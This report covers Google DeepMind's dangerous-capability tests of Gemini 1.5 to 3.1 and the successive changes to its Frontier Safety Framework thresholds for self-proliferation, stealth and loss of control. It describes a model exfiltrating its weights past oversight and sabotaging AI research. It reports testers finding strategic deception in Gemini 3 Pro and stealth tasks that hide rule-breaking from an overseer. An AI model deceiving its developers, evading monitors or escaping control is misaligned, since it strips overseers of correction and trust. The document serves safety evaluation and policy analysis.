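On that reading, Mowshowitz's remark fits two of the ten tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed every milestone on those two, so it should eventually complete them given enough attempts. If it passed each milestone only one time in ten, though, a task with three milestones would take about 1,000 full attempts. Each of the other eight tasks had at least one milestone that the agent never passed, so more attempts might never help unless it found another route to the goal, as agents sometimes did in the tests by Højmark and colleagues.

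Repeated failure does not prove that the chance of success is zero, however. On the task of implementing a research paper, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten runs at all four milestones. From these results, Phuong and colleagues put an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single full run would succeed. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same forty failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the limit is 185 single-step attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if it keeps its progress. An agent that failed every test run could therefore still be a concern if it can save its work and keep trying. Their calculation assumes that the four milestones are the only route to the goal and that the agent does not get better with practice.

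Later data on other agents suggest that repetition usually helps less than the independence assumption implies. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's analysis of METR tests in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. In 83% of cases, the attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. So an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. Zhao cautions that runs launched together can also fail together because they share infrastructure, which would make the agents look more consistent than they are.

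A better model could matter more than extra attempts. Højmark and colleagues point out that a slight fall in an agent's error rate can greatly raise its success on long tasks, so an ability may seem to appear suddenly. If the chance of passing each step rose from 56% to 75%, the chance of passing ten in a row would rise from 0.3% to 5.6%. At 90% per step, it would be 35%.

### How Mowshowitz and Google judged the results

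The rise from Gemini 1.0 to 1.5 did not alarm Mowshowitz. He considered 1.5 Pro about as risky as other models of roughly GPT-4's ability, with small gains for almost any activity but "nothing actively scary". He wrote that the testing process seemed robust and that he was happy with what Google had done, given what people already knew about similar models. He left open how well the process would work as capabilities advanced.

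He did, however, ask "Where are the results?" beside three steps in Google's list of its release process: red teaming (in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), external evaluations and assurance evaluations. This complaint about the report is partly unfair, because later in the same review he summarizes findings from the external and assurance tests, including the self-proliferation scores.

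Outside experts had access to the model for several weeks and could turn its safety features down or off. They chose their own tests and wrote their own reports, and Google DeepMind then rated the severity of their findings, which were brief. In Mowshowitz's summary, the experts raised concerns about representational harms and found marginal gains in hacking ability, but nothing important on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. He mentions no external test of self-proliferation, so the 56% appears to come from Google's own testing.

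Mowshowitz also thought that Google should have predicted what the model would be able to do before testing it. Developers could then reassess the risk, or "freak out", if a model turned out to be far more capable than expected. For the self-proliferation tests, a prediction would have let readers judge whether 25 milestones was more or less than Google expected. Mowshowitz also noted that Google's process did not include monitoring during training, which he considered mainly an efficiency problem for now but a more serious gap for future models.

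Shah and colleagues on Google DeepMind's safety team were more definite, writing in October 2024 that they considered the dangerous-capability tests of Gemini 1.5 sufficient to rule out extreme risk "with high confidence". For self-proliferation, this seems reasonable for the model as tested, which completed none of the ten tasks. It is less certain for the same model with better scaffolding or prompting.

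In her July 2024 talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong said that scores had risen by 20% on most of Google's dangerous-capability tests, and by 10% on some persuasion tests, in the two or three months between Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.5 Pro. The increase in milestones passed, from 36% to 56%, fits her 20% figure if she meant percentage points. She called the trend "really steep" and said that Google needed to define clear thresholds for when to act. The company had published its first thresholds two months earlier, in the Frontier Safety Framework.

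## The replication threshold in Google's safety framework, 2024 to 2026

Only the first of the four published versions of Google's Frontier Safety Framework contained a threshold for self-proliferation, and it lasted less than nine months. Google DeepMind dates the versions to May 2024 (1.0), February 2025 (2.0), September 2025 (3.0) and April 2026 (3.1). Since version 2.0, Google has covered the risk of losing control of an agent mainly through thresholds for evading oversight and for speeding up AI research.

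### Version 1.0: copies on rented hardware

In version 1.0, Google set seven CCLs in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine-learning research and development. The autonomy domain had one, Autonomy level 1, which described a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to "run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents". This covers most of the loop in the threat model. The remaining step, self-improvement, most closely matched the machine-learning domain, where the lower of two levels described a model that could, for example, triple the pace of algorithmic progress at a leading laboratory.

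Reaching Autonomy level 1 would take much more than passing the 2024 tests, because the model would have to find the money for its servers and keep its copies running. Google's definition did not specify how the model would obtain its own weights, much like METR's, which deliberately left out escape. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) considered the risks in all four domains beyond the reach of models at the time.

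Google gave two reasons for the threshold. An adaptable agent could do harm in many different ways, which makes the harm hard to predict, and an agent that gains its own resources could expand its activity without running out of money or computers. Google treated these risks as misuse, meaning that a person directs the agent to do harm. It deferred work on protection against AI systems that turn against people on their own. An agent would need much the same skills in both cases, but the safeguards differ because refusing harmful requests doesn't stop an agent that acts without being asked.

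Google aimed to test its models every time their "effective compute" grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Effective compute combines a model's size, data and computing power with improvements in algorithms. Google planned to make the warning tests easy enough that a model would pass them at least one testing interval before it reached the CCL. If a model passed before the safeguards were ready, Google would pause its development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

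In this plan, Google did not state what score on the ten self-proliferation tasks, in milestones or bits, would count as a pass. It also had not yet decided which safeguards each CCL required. Stein-Perlman, who had welcomed the 2024 tests, was disappointed by the framework and titled a post about it *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious*.

### Version 2.0: Google removes the threshold

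By February 2025 Google had removed the autonomy domain from the framework, leaving three misuse domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks, cyberattacks, and machine-learning research. Google also added an exploratory section on deceptive alignment, its term for the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), presented the new section as one of three main changes and did not mention the removal of the autonomy threshold.

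Google gave a reason in a footnote to the table of misuse thresholds. It wrote that its misalignment section now covered most of the advanced risk that the autonomy threshold had captured. For misuse, it judged that a model with this ability would need no heightened deployment safeguards, and that security at about level 2 on a scale developed by the research organization RAND would be adequate. The scale describes how well a developer protects its model weights against theft, and level 2 is near the bottom.

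Google's judgment about deployment is a better explanation for the removal than the security level. Under version 2.0, Google could not make a model that had reached a misuse CCL generally available until a governance body had approved its safety case, an argument that safeguards had made the risk acceptably low. If replication needs no special safeguards, a misuse CCL for it would have little effect. The security level cannot explain the removal, because Google recommended the same level for its CBRN and cyber CCLs and kept both.

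However, Google did not publish the threat models behind this judgment, and less than nine months earlier it had written that such a model could pose "difficult-to-predict and large-magnitude risks" if misused. Google may have reasoned, sensibly, that criminals can pay for servers and open accounts themselves, so an agent that does these things adds little to what they can already do, but it did not make this argument publicly.

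The new section had two CCLs for instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about what steps would serve a goal. A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". As a safeguard, Google proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Testers use a control evaluation, a form of red teaming, to check whether the monitor would still catch malicious behavior. A model reaches Level 2 when Google cannot rule out the same danger even with monitoring in place. Google proposed no safeguard for Level 2 and described the problem as a subject of active research.

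Situational awareness and stealth are different from the abilities in Autonomy level 1. For example, an agent that maintains Google's servers and tries to copy out its own weights would need situational awareness to discover where the weights are and who checks the logs. It would then need stealth to move the files without setting off an alarm. The steps that Autonomy level 1 described, which were earning money, renting a server and keeping a copy running, would come only after that.

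Google describes the machine-learning domain as partly about the "proliferation" of powerful models, meaning their spread to more people and groups rather than a model copying itself. In version 2.0, a model reached the lower research level if it substantially sped up AI progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It reached the higher level if it could automate all AI research and development at a competitive cost.

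### Version 3.0: misalignment moves towards research ability

In September 2025 Google kept the two instrumental-reasoning levels almost word for word but called the section containing them "illustrative only". It set no criteria for deciding whether the risk from a model at these levels was acceptable, and it excluded misalignment from its list of identified risk domains because the approach was still exploratory. These changes weakened the case for dropping the autonomy threshold, which Google had done seven months earlier, mainly by pointing to its misalignment section.

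Google's own description was more positive. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had expanded its rules to address misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. News outlets covered this, including Axios in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The expansion concerned the research thresholds. A developer would probably use a model that is good at AI research in its own development work, where the model might act in ways nobody had directed. Google therefore extended its safety case reviews, previously required only before external releases, to large-scale internal use of models that reach these thresholds.

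The word "autonomy" also disappeared from the names of Google's thresholds in version 3.0. Version 2.0 still had a "cyber autonomy" level, for automated attacks on poorly defended organizations, and a "machine learning R&D autonomy" level. Google dropped the first and renamed the second "automation".

One passage related to self-proliferation remains in version 3.1. In explaining why models with strong research ability need good security, Google added that security measures "also protect against the risk of the model exfiltrating itself", which means copying out its own weights. The passage concerns preventing a model from escaping, and the framework has no matching threshold for what the model could do if it escaped. Google recommends RAND's levels 3 and 4 for the two research CCLs, but acknowledges that RAND did not design its scale specifically for this kind of case.

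### Version 3.1: a lower class of threshold with firmer rules

In April 2026 Google merged misalignment and machine-learning research into one domain and turned Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 into the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL. Google changed the consequences of reaching the threshold much more than the definition, which stayed almost the same. Situational awareness was now the ability to "discover" and use relevant details of the model's setting, where Google had previously written "work out".

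| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL |
| Class of threshold | CCL, exploratory | CCL, illustrative | TCL |
| Scale of harm | Severe | Severe | Significant but not severe |
| Response when a model reaches it | Automated monitoring in high-stakes deployments | Possible automated monitoring in high-stakes internal deployments | Periodic risk assessments, and more safeguards if the risk is unacceptable |
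| Criteria for accepting the risk | Outline of future safety cases | None | Yes |
| Higher level for models that evade monitoring | Yes | Yes | No |

Once a model reaches the TCL, Google will periodically assess how much misalignment risk remains with its safeguards in place. The assessments can take into account the model's inclinations and abilities as well as Google's defenses. They also cover high-risk internal uses, such as having the model build Google's security infrastructure or automate AI research. Google can accept the risk if its safeguards have reduced the risk of significant harm to an acceptable level, or if the model is very unlikely to have the inclinations that would make it dangerous. One of these conditions must hold before Google releases the model externally or puts it to a high-risk internal use, but Google can develop the model further without meeting either.

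Models at the TCL still face lighter rules than models at a CCL. Google uses early warning tests to judge how close a model is to the TCL, but it sets formal alert thresholds only for CCLs. It doesn't require a safety case at the TCL or recommend a particular security level. It asks only for protection that it considers adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. This is odd given the sentence about exfiltration. A model with high stealth but moderate research ability might be among the most likely to exfiltrate its own weights, yet the recommended security levels in this domain apply only to the research CCLs.

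Google had treated this ability as a possible route to severe harm for over a year before the demotion, and it did not explain why it now expects only significant harm. One reason may be that the research CCLs, in the same domain, now represent the severe end of the risk. Version 3.1 has no counterpart to Level 2, so the framework no longer marks the point at which a monitor stops being enough. The regular assessments could still identify that point, since they cover how effective the safeguards are and how likely a model is to get around them.

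The longest outside comment on these changes is *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI, an AI policy research organization. The reviewer welcomed TCLs as good practice because they start risk management before harm becomes severe, and recommended that other companies consider something similar. But the reviewer found the definition of the stealth TCL "notably vague" and could not tell which tests Google would use to decide whether a model had reached it, even though this was arguably the most important TCL to get right. The reviewer also criticized Google for not specifying when it would involve outside experts or who could block a deployment.

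The criticism of the definition is fair, and the problem goes back to version 2.0. Whether Google can "rule out" a loss of control depends on the strength of its evidence as well as on the model, so two careful assessors could test the same model and disagree. Autonomy level 1 was easier to check in principle, because a copy either is or isn't running on a server that the model rented.

Rijo (2026) reported in a marketing trade press article, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI capability*, that version 3.1 was still the newest edition in late September 2026. The following month, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) grouped the company's assessments of the research CCLs and the stealth TCL under the heading "Loss of Control".

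### Whether other thresholds can replace it

Google's choice of a stealth threshold makes most sense for a model that acts on its own initiative. A Gemini agent would have to get its weights past Google's oversight before it could start an independent copy of itself. If it lacks the stealth to do that, its skill at renting servers matters much less. A stealth threshold therefore applies earlier on the path to harm, and it also covers harm that involves no copying, such as a model deliberately weakening the security software it is helping to write.

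The order is different if someone such as a thief or a dishonest employee already has the weights, because the model then doesn't need to escape by itself and needs only the skills in Autonomy level 1. Stealth tests do not measure those skills. Google's footnote addressed misuse only with an unexplained judgment that ordinary safeguards and modest security would be enough.

Research ability is a weaker substitute than stealth. The higher research CCL in version 3.1 describes a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. Renting a server and keeping a copy running on it is probably much easier than replacing such a team. If so, a model could become able to replicate well before it reached that CCL, and Google would get no warning from it. A research threshold is still worth having, because a model that could improve AI might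 well produce successors able to replicate.

Google had tested two generations of Gemini on the same ten tasks. It can still run them, but later versions of the framework have no threshold that requires them, so outsiders can no longer expect an assessment of replication for each new model. This makes forecasting harder, because identifying a trend requires repeated measurements.

Dropping the CCL may have been reasonable, but Google could still have measured replication regularly. OpenAI took a middle course. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a comparison of three developers' rules, lists autonomous replication among OpenAI's lower-priority areas and deceptive alignment as Google's entry at that level. In early 2025 Google had no lower class of threshold to which it could move replication. It has had one, the TCL, since April 2026, and wrote that it may add TCLs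 for further risks as its threat modeling develops.

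## Gemini 2.0 and 2.5: tests of research ability, stealth and situational awareness

Google published almost nothing about autonomy for Gemini 2.0, whose first models came out in December 2024. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) mentions in a single bullet point that the company ran the Frontier Safety Framework's evaluations, but it gives no scores and no verdict on any CCL. The more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro has no card. Google released it only as an experimental model, according to a footnote in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's list of its cards.

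Google wrote in the May 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a CCL. It compared the two generations on hacking but not on stealth or situational awareness. It had changed those two sets of tests too much since Gemini 2.0 for the scores to be comparable. Google released the first Gemini 2.0 models two months before it removed Autonomy level 1, its replication threshold, from the framework, but neither the 2.0 Flash card nor the Gemini 2.5 documents contain a verdict on that level.

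### What Google tested in Gemini 2.5

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (Gemini Team, 2025), in June. The report's table of framework results covers CBRN, cybersecurity, machine-learning research and deceptive alignment, but not self-proliferation, and the word does not appear in the safety section. Google concluded that the model had reached none of the seven CCLs in the table.

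Google ran the three sets of hacking challenges from the March 2024 study on Gemini 2.5, so hacking scores can be tracked from Gemini 1.0 onwards. The published self-proliferation scores for Gemini stop at 1.5 Pro. Google gave no reason for the difference, but one obstacle may have been internet access, which it no longer allowed in its tests for security reasons. It dropped five hacking challenges and two research tasks that needed internet access. The same rule would have made several of the 2024 self-proliferation tasks impossible, such as setting up an email account.

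In August 2025 Google also published results for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The table shows both models' scores on the tests closest to self-proliferation.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Related part of self-proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 hacking challenges (easy, medium, hard) | 74/76, 11/13, 1/13 | 73/76, 13/13, 3/13 | Taking over computers |
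| Key hacking skills (easy, medium, hard) | 7/8, 14/28, 6/12 | 6/8, 17/28, 4/12 | Taking over computers and staying hidden |
| RE-Bench, average score | 0.73 (March version) | 0.96 | Self-improvement |
| Situational awareness | 2/11 | 3/11 | Finding and changing its own settings |
| Stealth | 2/5 | 1/4 | Getting past oversight |

### Hacking

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved many more of the 2024 challenges than 1.5 Pro had. By then, the easy and medium sets were too easy and the hard set was still too difficult, so all three gave little information about progress since Gemini 2.0. Better models were only part of the reason for the higher scores. Google notes in a footnote to the May card that 1.5 Pro's own scores had risen significantly since its original report, probably because of further training and better scaffolding. If Google had repeated the 2024 self-proliferation tests, 1.5 Pro might also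 have passed more than its original 56% of milestones.

Google added 48 challenges that cover four skills: researching a target, writing attack software, using existing tools and staying hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved six of the 12 hardest, which are at the level of an experienced professional. A challenge counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in up to 50 attempts. Deep Think later solved only four, but Google had made some challenges harder by then.

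With these results, 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold for the first time. The relevant CCL describes a model that could cut the cost of high-impact cyberattacks at least tenfold. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, and no model reached the CCL in the additional tests.

An agent that can hack could steal computing power instead of renting it, and skill at staying hidden would help it keep that power. But the 2024 challenges end when the agent retrieves a secret from a simulated server, so a high score does not show that the agent could install a language model there, or keep control of the server for a week while its owner tried to remove the intruder.

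### Research ability

METR's RE-Bench measures how well an agent does machine-learning research on small, self-contained problems. It has seven tasks, each sized so that a human expert can make significant progress in eight hours. In one, the agent has to speed up a program that fine-tunes a language model without changing the resulting model.

The scoring compares the agent's solution with a poor but valid solution that the agent receives at the start, and with a good one by the task's author. If these three have raw scores y, yₛ and yᵣ, the normalized score is

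(y − yₛ) / (yᵣ − yₛ)

The starting solution therefore scores 0 and the author's scores 1. For example, if the starting program takes 100 minutes and the author's takes 60, an agent that gets the time down to 70 minutes scores (70 − 100) / (60 − 100) = 0.75, and one that gets it down to 50 minutes scores 1.25.

Google used the five tasks that don't need the internet and gave the agent a total of 32 hours for each, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Only the best run counted, except on one task where the agent couldn't see its own score and so couldn't pick out its best attempt. *Gemini 2.5* reports that the best solutions scored between 50% and 125% as high as the best expert-written ones, and that the model did better than the expert in two cases.

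A typical run was much worse. In the text of the May card, Google put the model's average at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, but the summary table in the same card lists an average score of 0.73, recalculated with METR's method. The two figures probably differ because most runs made modest progress and a few went very well.

For self-improvement, the best run is probably the fairer measure, since an agent can time each new version of its software and keep the fastest. In the other steps of self-proliferation, a clumsy attempt can do damage that a better attempt elsewhere would not undo, such as getting the agent's cloud account banned.

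Google set its alert threshold for research above human performance because it expected AI systems to match people sooner on short tasks that require little background than on other work. This is sensible, but Google did not publish the threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how far Deep Think's average of 0.96 fell below it. For the lower of the two research CCLs, which concerns speeding up AI progress, Google's verdict on both models was only "likely no". It had no dedicated test for that level and relied on the models' failure to reach the alert threshold for the higher one.

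RE-Bench covers roughly the same part of the threat model as the three machine-learning tasks in the 2024 tests. A high score suggests that an agent with a working computer could improve the software it runs on. The testers supply the computer, so the score is little evidence of whether the agent could get one or pay for it.

### Stealth and situational awareness

Google's stealth and situational-awareness tests come from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025). They study scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. They argue that a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm this way, because a model that does not understand its setting will miss its opportunities and one that cannot hide what it is doing will get caught. If tests show that a model lacks either ability, its developer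 can make a safety case without knowing what the model is inclined to do. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues made such a case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 11 situational-awareness challenges test whether an agent can work out facts about the software around it and change that software to reach a goal, often by lifting a restriction on itself. They include a version of the angry-email test that Google gave Gemini 1.0. In the five stealth challenges, the agent must achieve an illicit objective without raising suspicion. For example, a customer-support agent can resolve more requests by breaking the company's rules, but must keep an overseer from noticing. Google compares the stealth scores with those of people who attempted the same challenges.

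Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted each of the 11 situational-awareness challenges 50 times and failed every attempt at eight of them. Its best success rate was 42%, on a challenge that required the agent to give itself access to more tools. According to *Gemini 2.5*, the model often failed to reason through its situation and find a credible strategy. Fifty failures in a row imply, at 95% confidence, that the chance of success in a single attempt is below about 6%, so these results are more informative than the ten runs per milestone in 2024. They apply only to the scaffolding that Google used.

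The model did better at stealth, with some success on three of the five challenges. It came close to human performance on two of them, with success rates of about 44% and 35%. The safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore depends mostly on its poor situational awareness, and a successor that improved only in situational awareness could quickly undermine that case.

Deep Think solved three situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Google left out a fifth stealth challenge that earlier models had solved and assumed that Deep Think would solve it too, which would bring its total to two of five, the same as 2.5 Pro's. But Deep Think struggled with at least one stealth challenge on which 2.5 Pro had been close to human performance, and it matched people on a different one. With so few challenges, a change of one in the total is weak evidence of progress. Google judged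 Deep Think's situational awareness to be on par with earlier models'. Google used both sets of tests again for Gemini 3, though in that model's safety report it still called its approach to misalignment "exploratory".

The situational-awareness results are the more reassuring for self-proliferation, since an agent has to find its own files, settings and permissions before it can copy or repair itself. They are good evidence against an unprompted escape but weaker evidence about misuse, because a person who sets up the agent can tell it where everything is. Neither set of challenges covers earning money or keeping a server running.

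Google ran these tests on the March version of 2.5 Pro and did not repeat them for the May preview, because the March version had not reached an alert threshold in this area. In the May card, Google wrote that in such cases it "can assume" that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the CCL. Google was slightly more cautious in the June report, where it called such models "unlikely" to reach it.

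### Outside tests and long runs

An external group also tested the May preview for what Google calls "autonomous systems risks". These tests covered deception, scheming and sabotage; *Gemini 2.5* does not mention any tests of acquiring money or computers. The group gave the model goals that required such behavior and found it about as capable of scheming as the other models they had evaluated. In the runs where it schemed, they judged it not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm, but thought minor harms were possible, such as exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.

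None of Google's own tests shows whether an agent can pursue a goal for weeks, as it would have to do to sustain itself. The best evidence on this in *Gemini 2.5* comes from Joel Zhang, an independent developer who had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue. The agent finished the game in May 2025 after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the scaffolding. In a second run, with fixed scaffolding and no human help, it took 406.5 hours.

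That is far longer than any run in the RE-Bench tests, and the agent kept returning to its long-term goals after setbacks. But it had advantages that an agent on a rented server would lack. Zhang's program translated the screen into text, and the game has fixed rules and no one trying to shut the player down. Once the agent's history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. METR's agents had got stuck in loops on much shorter tasks in 2023, so persistence had clearly improved, but the tendency to repeat actions remained.

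### The dispute over late safety documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that critics saw this as a breach of public promises. At the White House in 2023, Google had pledged to publish reports on major new models, including safety evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

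A short card followed 22 days after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing. Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". On April 28 it added 17 pages of results from specific evaluations, and the full technical report came out in late June.

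The dispute resumed in August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a set timeline, and to name the outside bodies that test its models (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google answered that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute. But it told TIME that it had given the institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the March release.

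The critics were right that the documents came late. It is less clear whether Google broke its word, because the pledges quoted in the news coverage do not set a deadline. Google's head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, had also defended the missing report by calling the model an "experimental" release, but this defense was weak because, as TIME noted, Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. The delay mattered most for hacking, because the March version had reached the cyber alert threshold and the public had been using it for more than a month before Google published detailed test results.

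## Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro: mixed scores and signs of test awareness

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published its safety report the same month, a much shorter wait than for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google concluded that the model had reached none of the CCLs. As with 2.5, the tests closest to self-proliferation covered hacking, AI research, stealth and situational awareness. None of them required the agent to rent a server or run a copy of itself.

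*A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* (Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, 2025), the launch announcement, contains the closest thing to evidence about earning money. It reports that on Vending-Bench 2, a test of long-term planning, Gemini 3 Pro ran a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year and made more money than other leading models, without drifting off task. This suggests better persistence than 2.5 Pro showed when it played Pokémon. But in the simulation, Gemini 3 Pro did not have to pass identity checks or deal with a bank that might close its account.

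### Stealth and situational awareness

Gemini 3 Pro solved three of the 11 situational-awareness challenges, which test whether an agent can understand and change its own setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved two of 11. Gemini 3 Pro also solved one of four stealth challenges, in which the agent has to pursue an illicit goal unnoticed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved two of five.

The stealth totals are hard to compare because Google gave inconsistent counts of the challenges. It listed five when explaining its threat models and four when describing its methods, and it scored Gemini 3 Pro out of four. If Google left out the same challenge it had omitted for 2.5 Deep Think, and Gemini 3 Pro would have solved it, the model's total would be two of five, the same as 2.5 Pro's.

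A challenge can also count as unsolved in the totals even if the agent sometimes succeeds. For example, 2.5 Pro had some success on three situational-awareness challenges but got credit for two. The success rates on individual challenges are a better guide, and Google based them on 50 attempts for every model except Deep Think. By this measure, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro did not consistently improve on 2.5 Pro and in many cases scored lower. It made notable gains on two situational-awareness challenges, "read logs" and "approved directories", but did much worse than the 2.5 models on the stealth challenge "Oversight Pattern".

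Google ran these tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, which it considered similar to the final one. In Google's threat model, an AI system needs basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions. Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro did not meet either requirement.

### Research ability

Google again left out the two RE-Bench tasks that need internet access and gave the agent 16 two-hour attempts at each of the other five. Google wanted to estimate the typical best result from 16 attempts, but a single set of 16 would have made that estimate depend too much on luck.

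The testers therefore ran each task 24 times and used a statistical method called bootstrapping. They drew random samples of 16 runs, took the best score in each, and derived a confidence interval from the spread of these best scores. If a sample can include the same run more than once, as is usual in bootstrapping, the best of the 24 runs appears in only about half of the samples, so a single lucky run raises the result without determining it. Google instead averaged all the runs for the Scaling Law Experiment, the task with hidden scores.

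Gemini 3 Pro scored about twice as high as the 2.5 models on the Scaling Law Experiment and on Optimize LLM Foundry, which involves speeding up a fine-tuning program. It scored about the same on the other three tasks. Its overall average was 1.04, according to the next model's card, compared with 0.96 for 2.5 Deep Think. Google described the aggregate as "substantially below" the alert threshold, so the unpublished threshold must be well above 1, the score for matching an expert's solution.

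As with Gemini 2.5, Google also inferred from this result that the model had not reached the lower research CCL. It argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low even there is unlikely to accelerate the whole field. That is reasonable if the scores really are low. A separate problem is that the CCL describes a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development", and no test before release can establish how people will use a model.

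### What outside testers found

Several outside groups tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro with their own methods. Google did not name them in the safety report. In the launch announcement, it said it had given the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained independent assessments from Apollo, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others, but it did not say who had tested what.

One group tested whether Gemini 3 Pro could sabotage AI research. If Google uses a scheming model to help develop its successors, the model could deliberately spoil that work. It might also use its access to weaken the monitoring that would otherwise stop it from copying out its weights. The testers found Gemini 3 Pro better at sabotage than earlier Gemini models, but it did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage. Both the testers and Google's own experts judged that the model was unlikely to be able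 to cause a catastrophe this way by itself while Google used it internally.

Outside testers also examined whether the model was inclined to deceive a user or developer about what it had done, or to sabotage research when nobody was monitoring it. They found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts accepted that users might encounter such deception in rare situations, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not good enough at stealth or situational awareness.

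Google thus responded to evidence of a bad inclination by citing evidence of weak ability. This logic is sound, and Google also used it in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it makes the whole conclusion depend on the ability scores. Google published neither the rate of deception nor a description of the circumstances in which it occurred, so outsiders cannot judge how limited those circumstances were.

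### Comparing Gemini 3 Pro with earlier models

The biggest improvement was in hacking. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's test of key hacking skills, up from six for 2.5 Pro. It solved two of the 11 through an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts concluded that it could probably have solved them in the intended way. The result put the model over the cyber alert threshold. To check whether it had also reached the CCL, Google used 13 new challenges that simulate an entire attack, in which the agent may have to research the target, break in, map the network and then break in again. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them.

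Some of the jump from six to 11 may come from a better test setup. Google gave Gemini 3 Pro tools that earlier models lacked, including web search and a tool for reading long files. It also let the agent take more than the 40 steps allowed for earlier models. Google warned that these changes prevent "a strict apples-to-apples comparison", but it preferred to measure the newest model accurately, since older ones are further from the CCLs. It also cited larger attempt budgets as a reason for caution, yet it lists 75 attempts per challenge for Gemini 3 Pro and 100 for 2.5 Pro.

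Google made this statement only about the hacking tests. Its preference is right for early warning, because the tests should show what the newest model can do with the best tools available. But the loss is considerable for forecasting. Google could have avoided it by also running the new model with the old setup, which would have shown how much of the improvement came from the model.

The Gemini 2.5 tests allowed no internet access. The search tool gives an agent some access, but not enough to attempt the 2024 self-proliferation tasks that involve opening accounts.

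### Gemini 3.1 Pro

In February 2026 Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is based on 3 Pro but much more capable in general. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the web version of the model card, shows that 3.1 Pro scored 33.5% on APEX-Agents, a test of long professional tasks, compared with 18.4% for 3 Pro. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, it scored 77.1%, compared with 31.1% for 3 Pro.

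Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) summarizes the safety results in a table and refers readers to the November report on 3 Pro for more details. Google did not write a new safety report for 3.1 Pro. Most of the tests used the more expensive Deep Think mode.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, average score | 1.04 | 1.27 |
| Situational awareness | 3 of 11 solved | Almost 100% success on three challenges, no total published |
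| Stealth | 1 of 4 solved | "Similarly to Gemini 3 Pro", no total published |
| Hacking | 11 of 12 hard challenges, 0 of 13 whole attacks | Better than 3 Pro, no scores published |
| Alert thresholds reached | Hacking | Hacking |
| CCLs reached | None | None |

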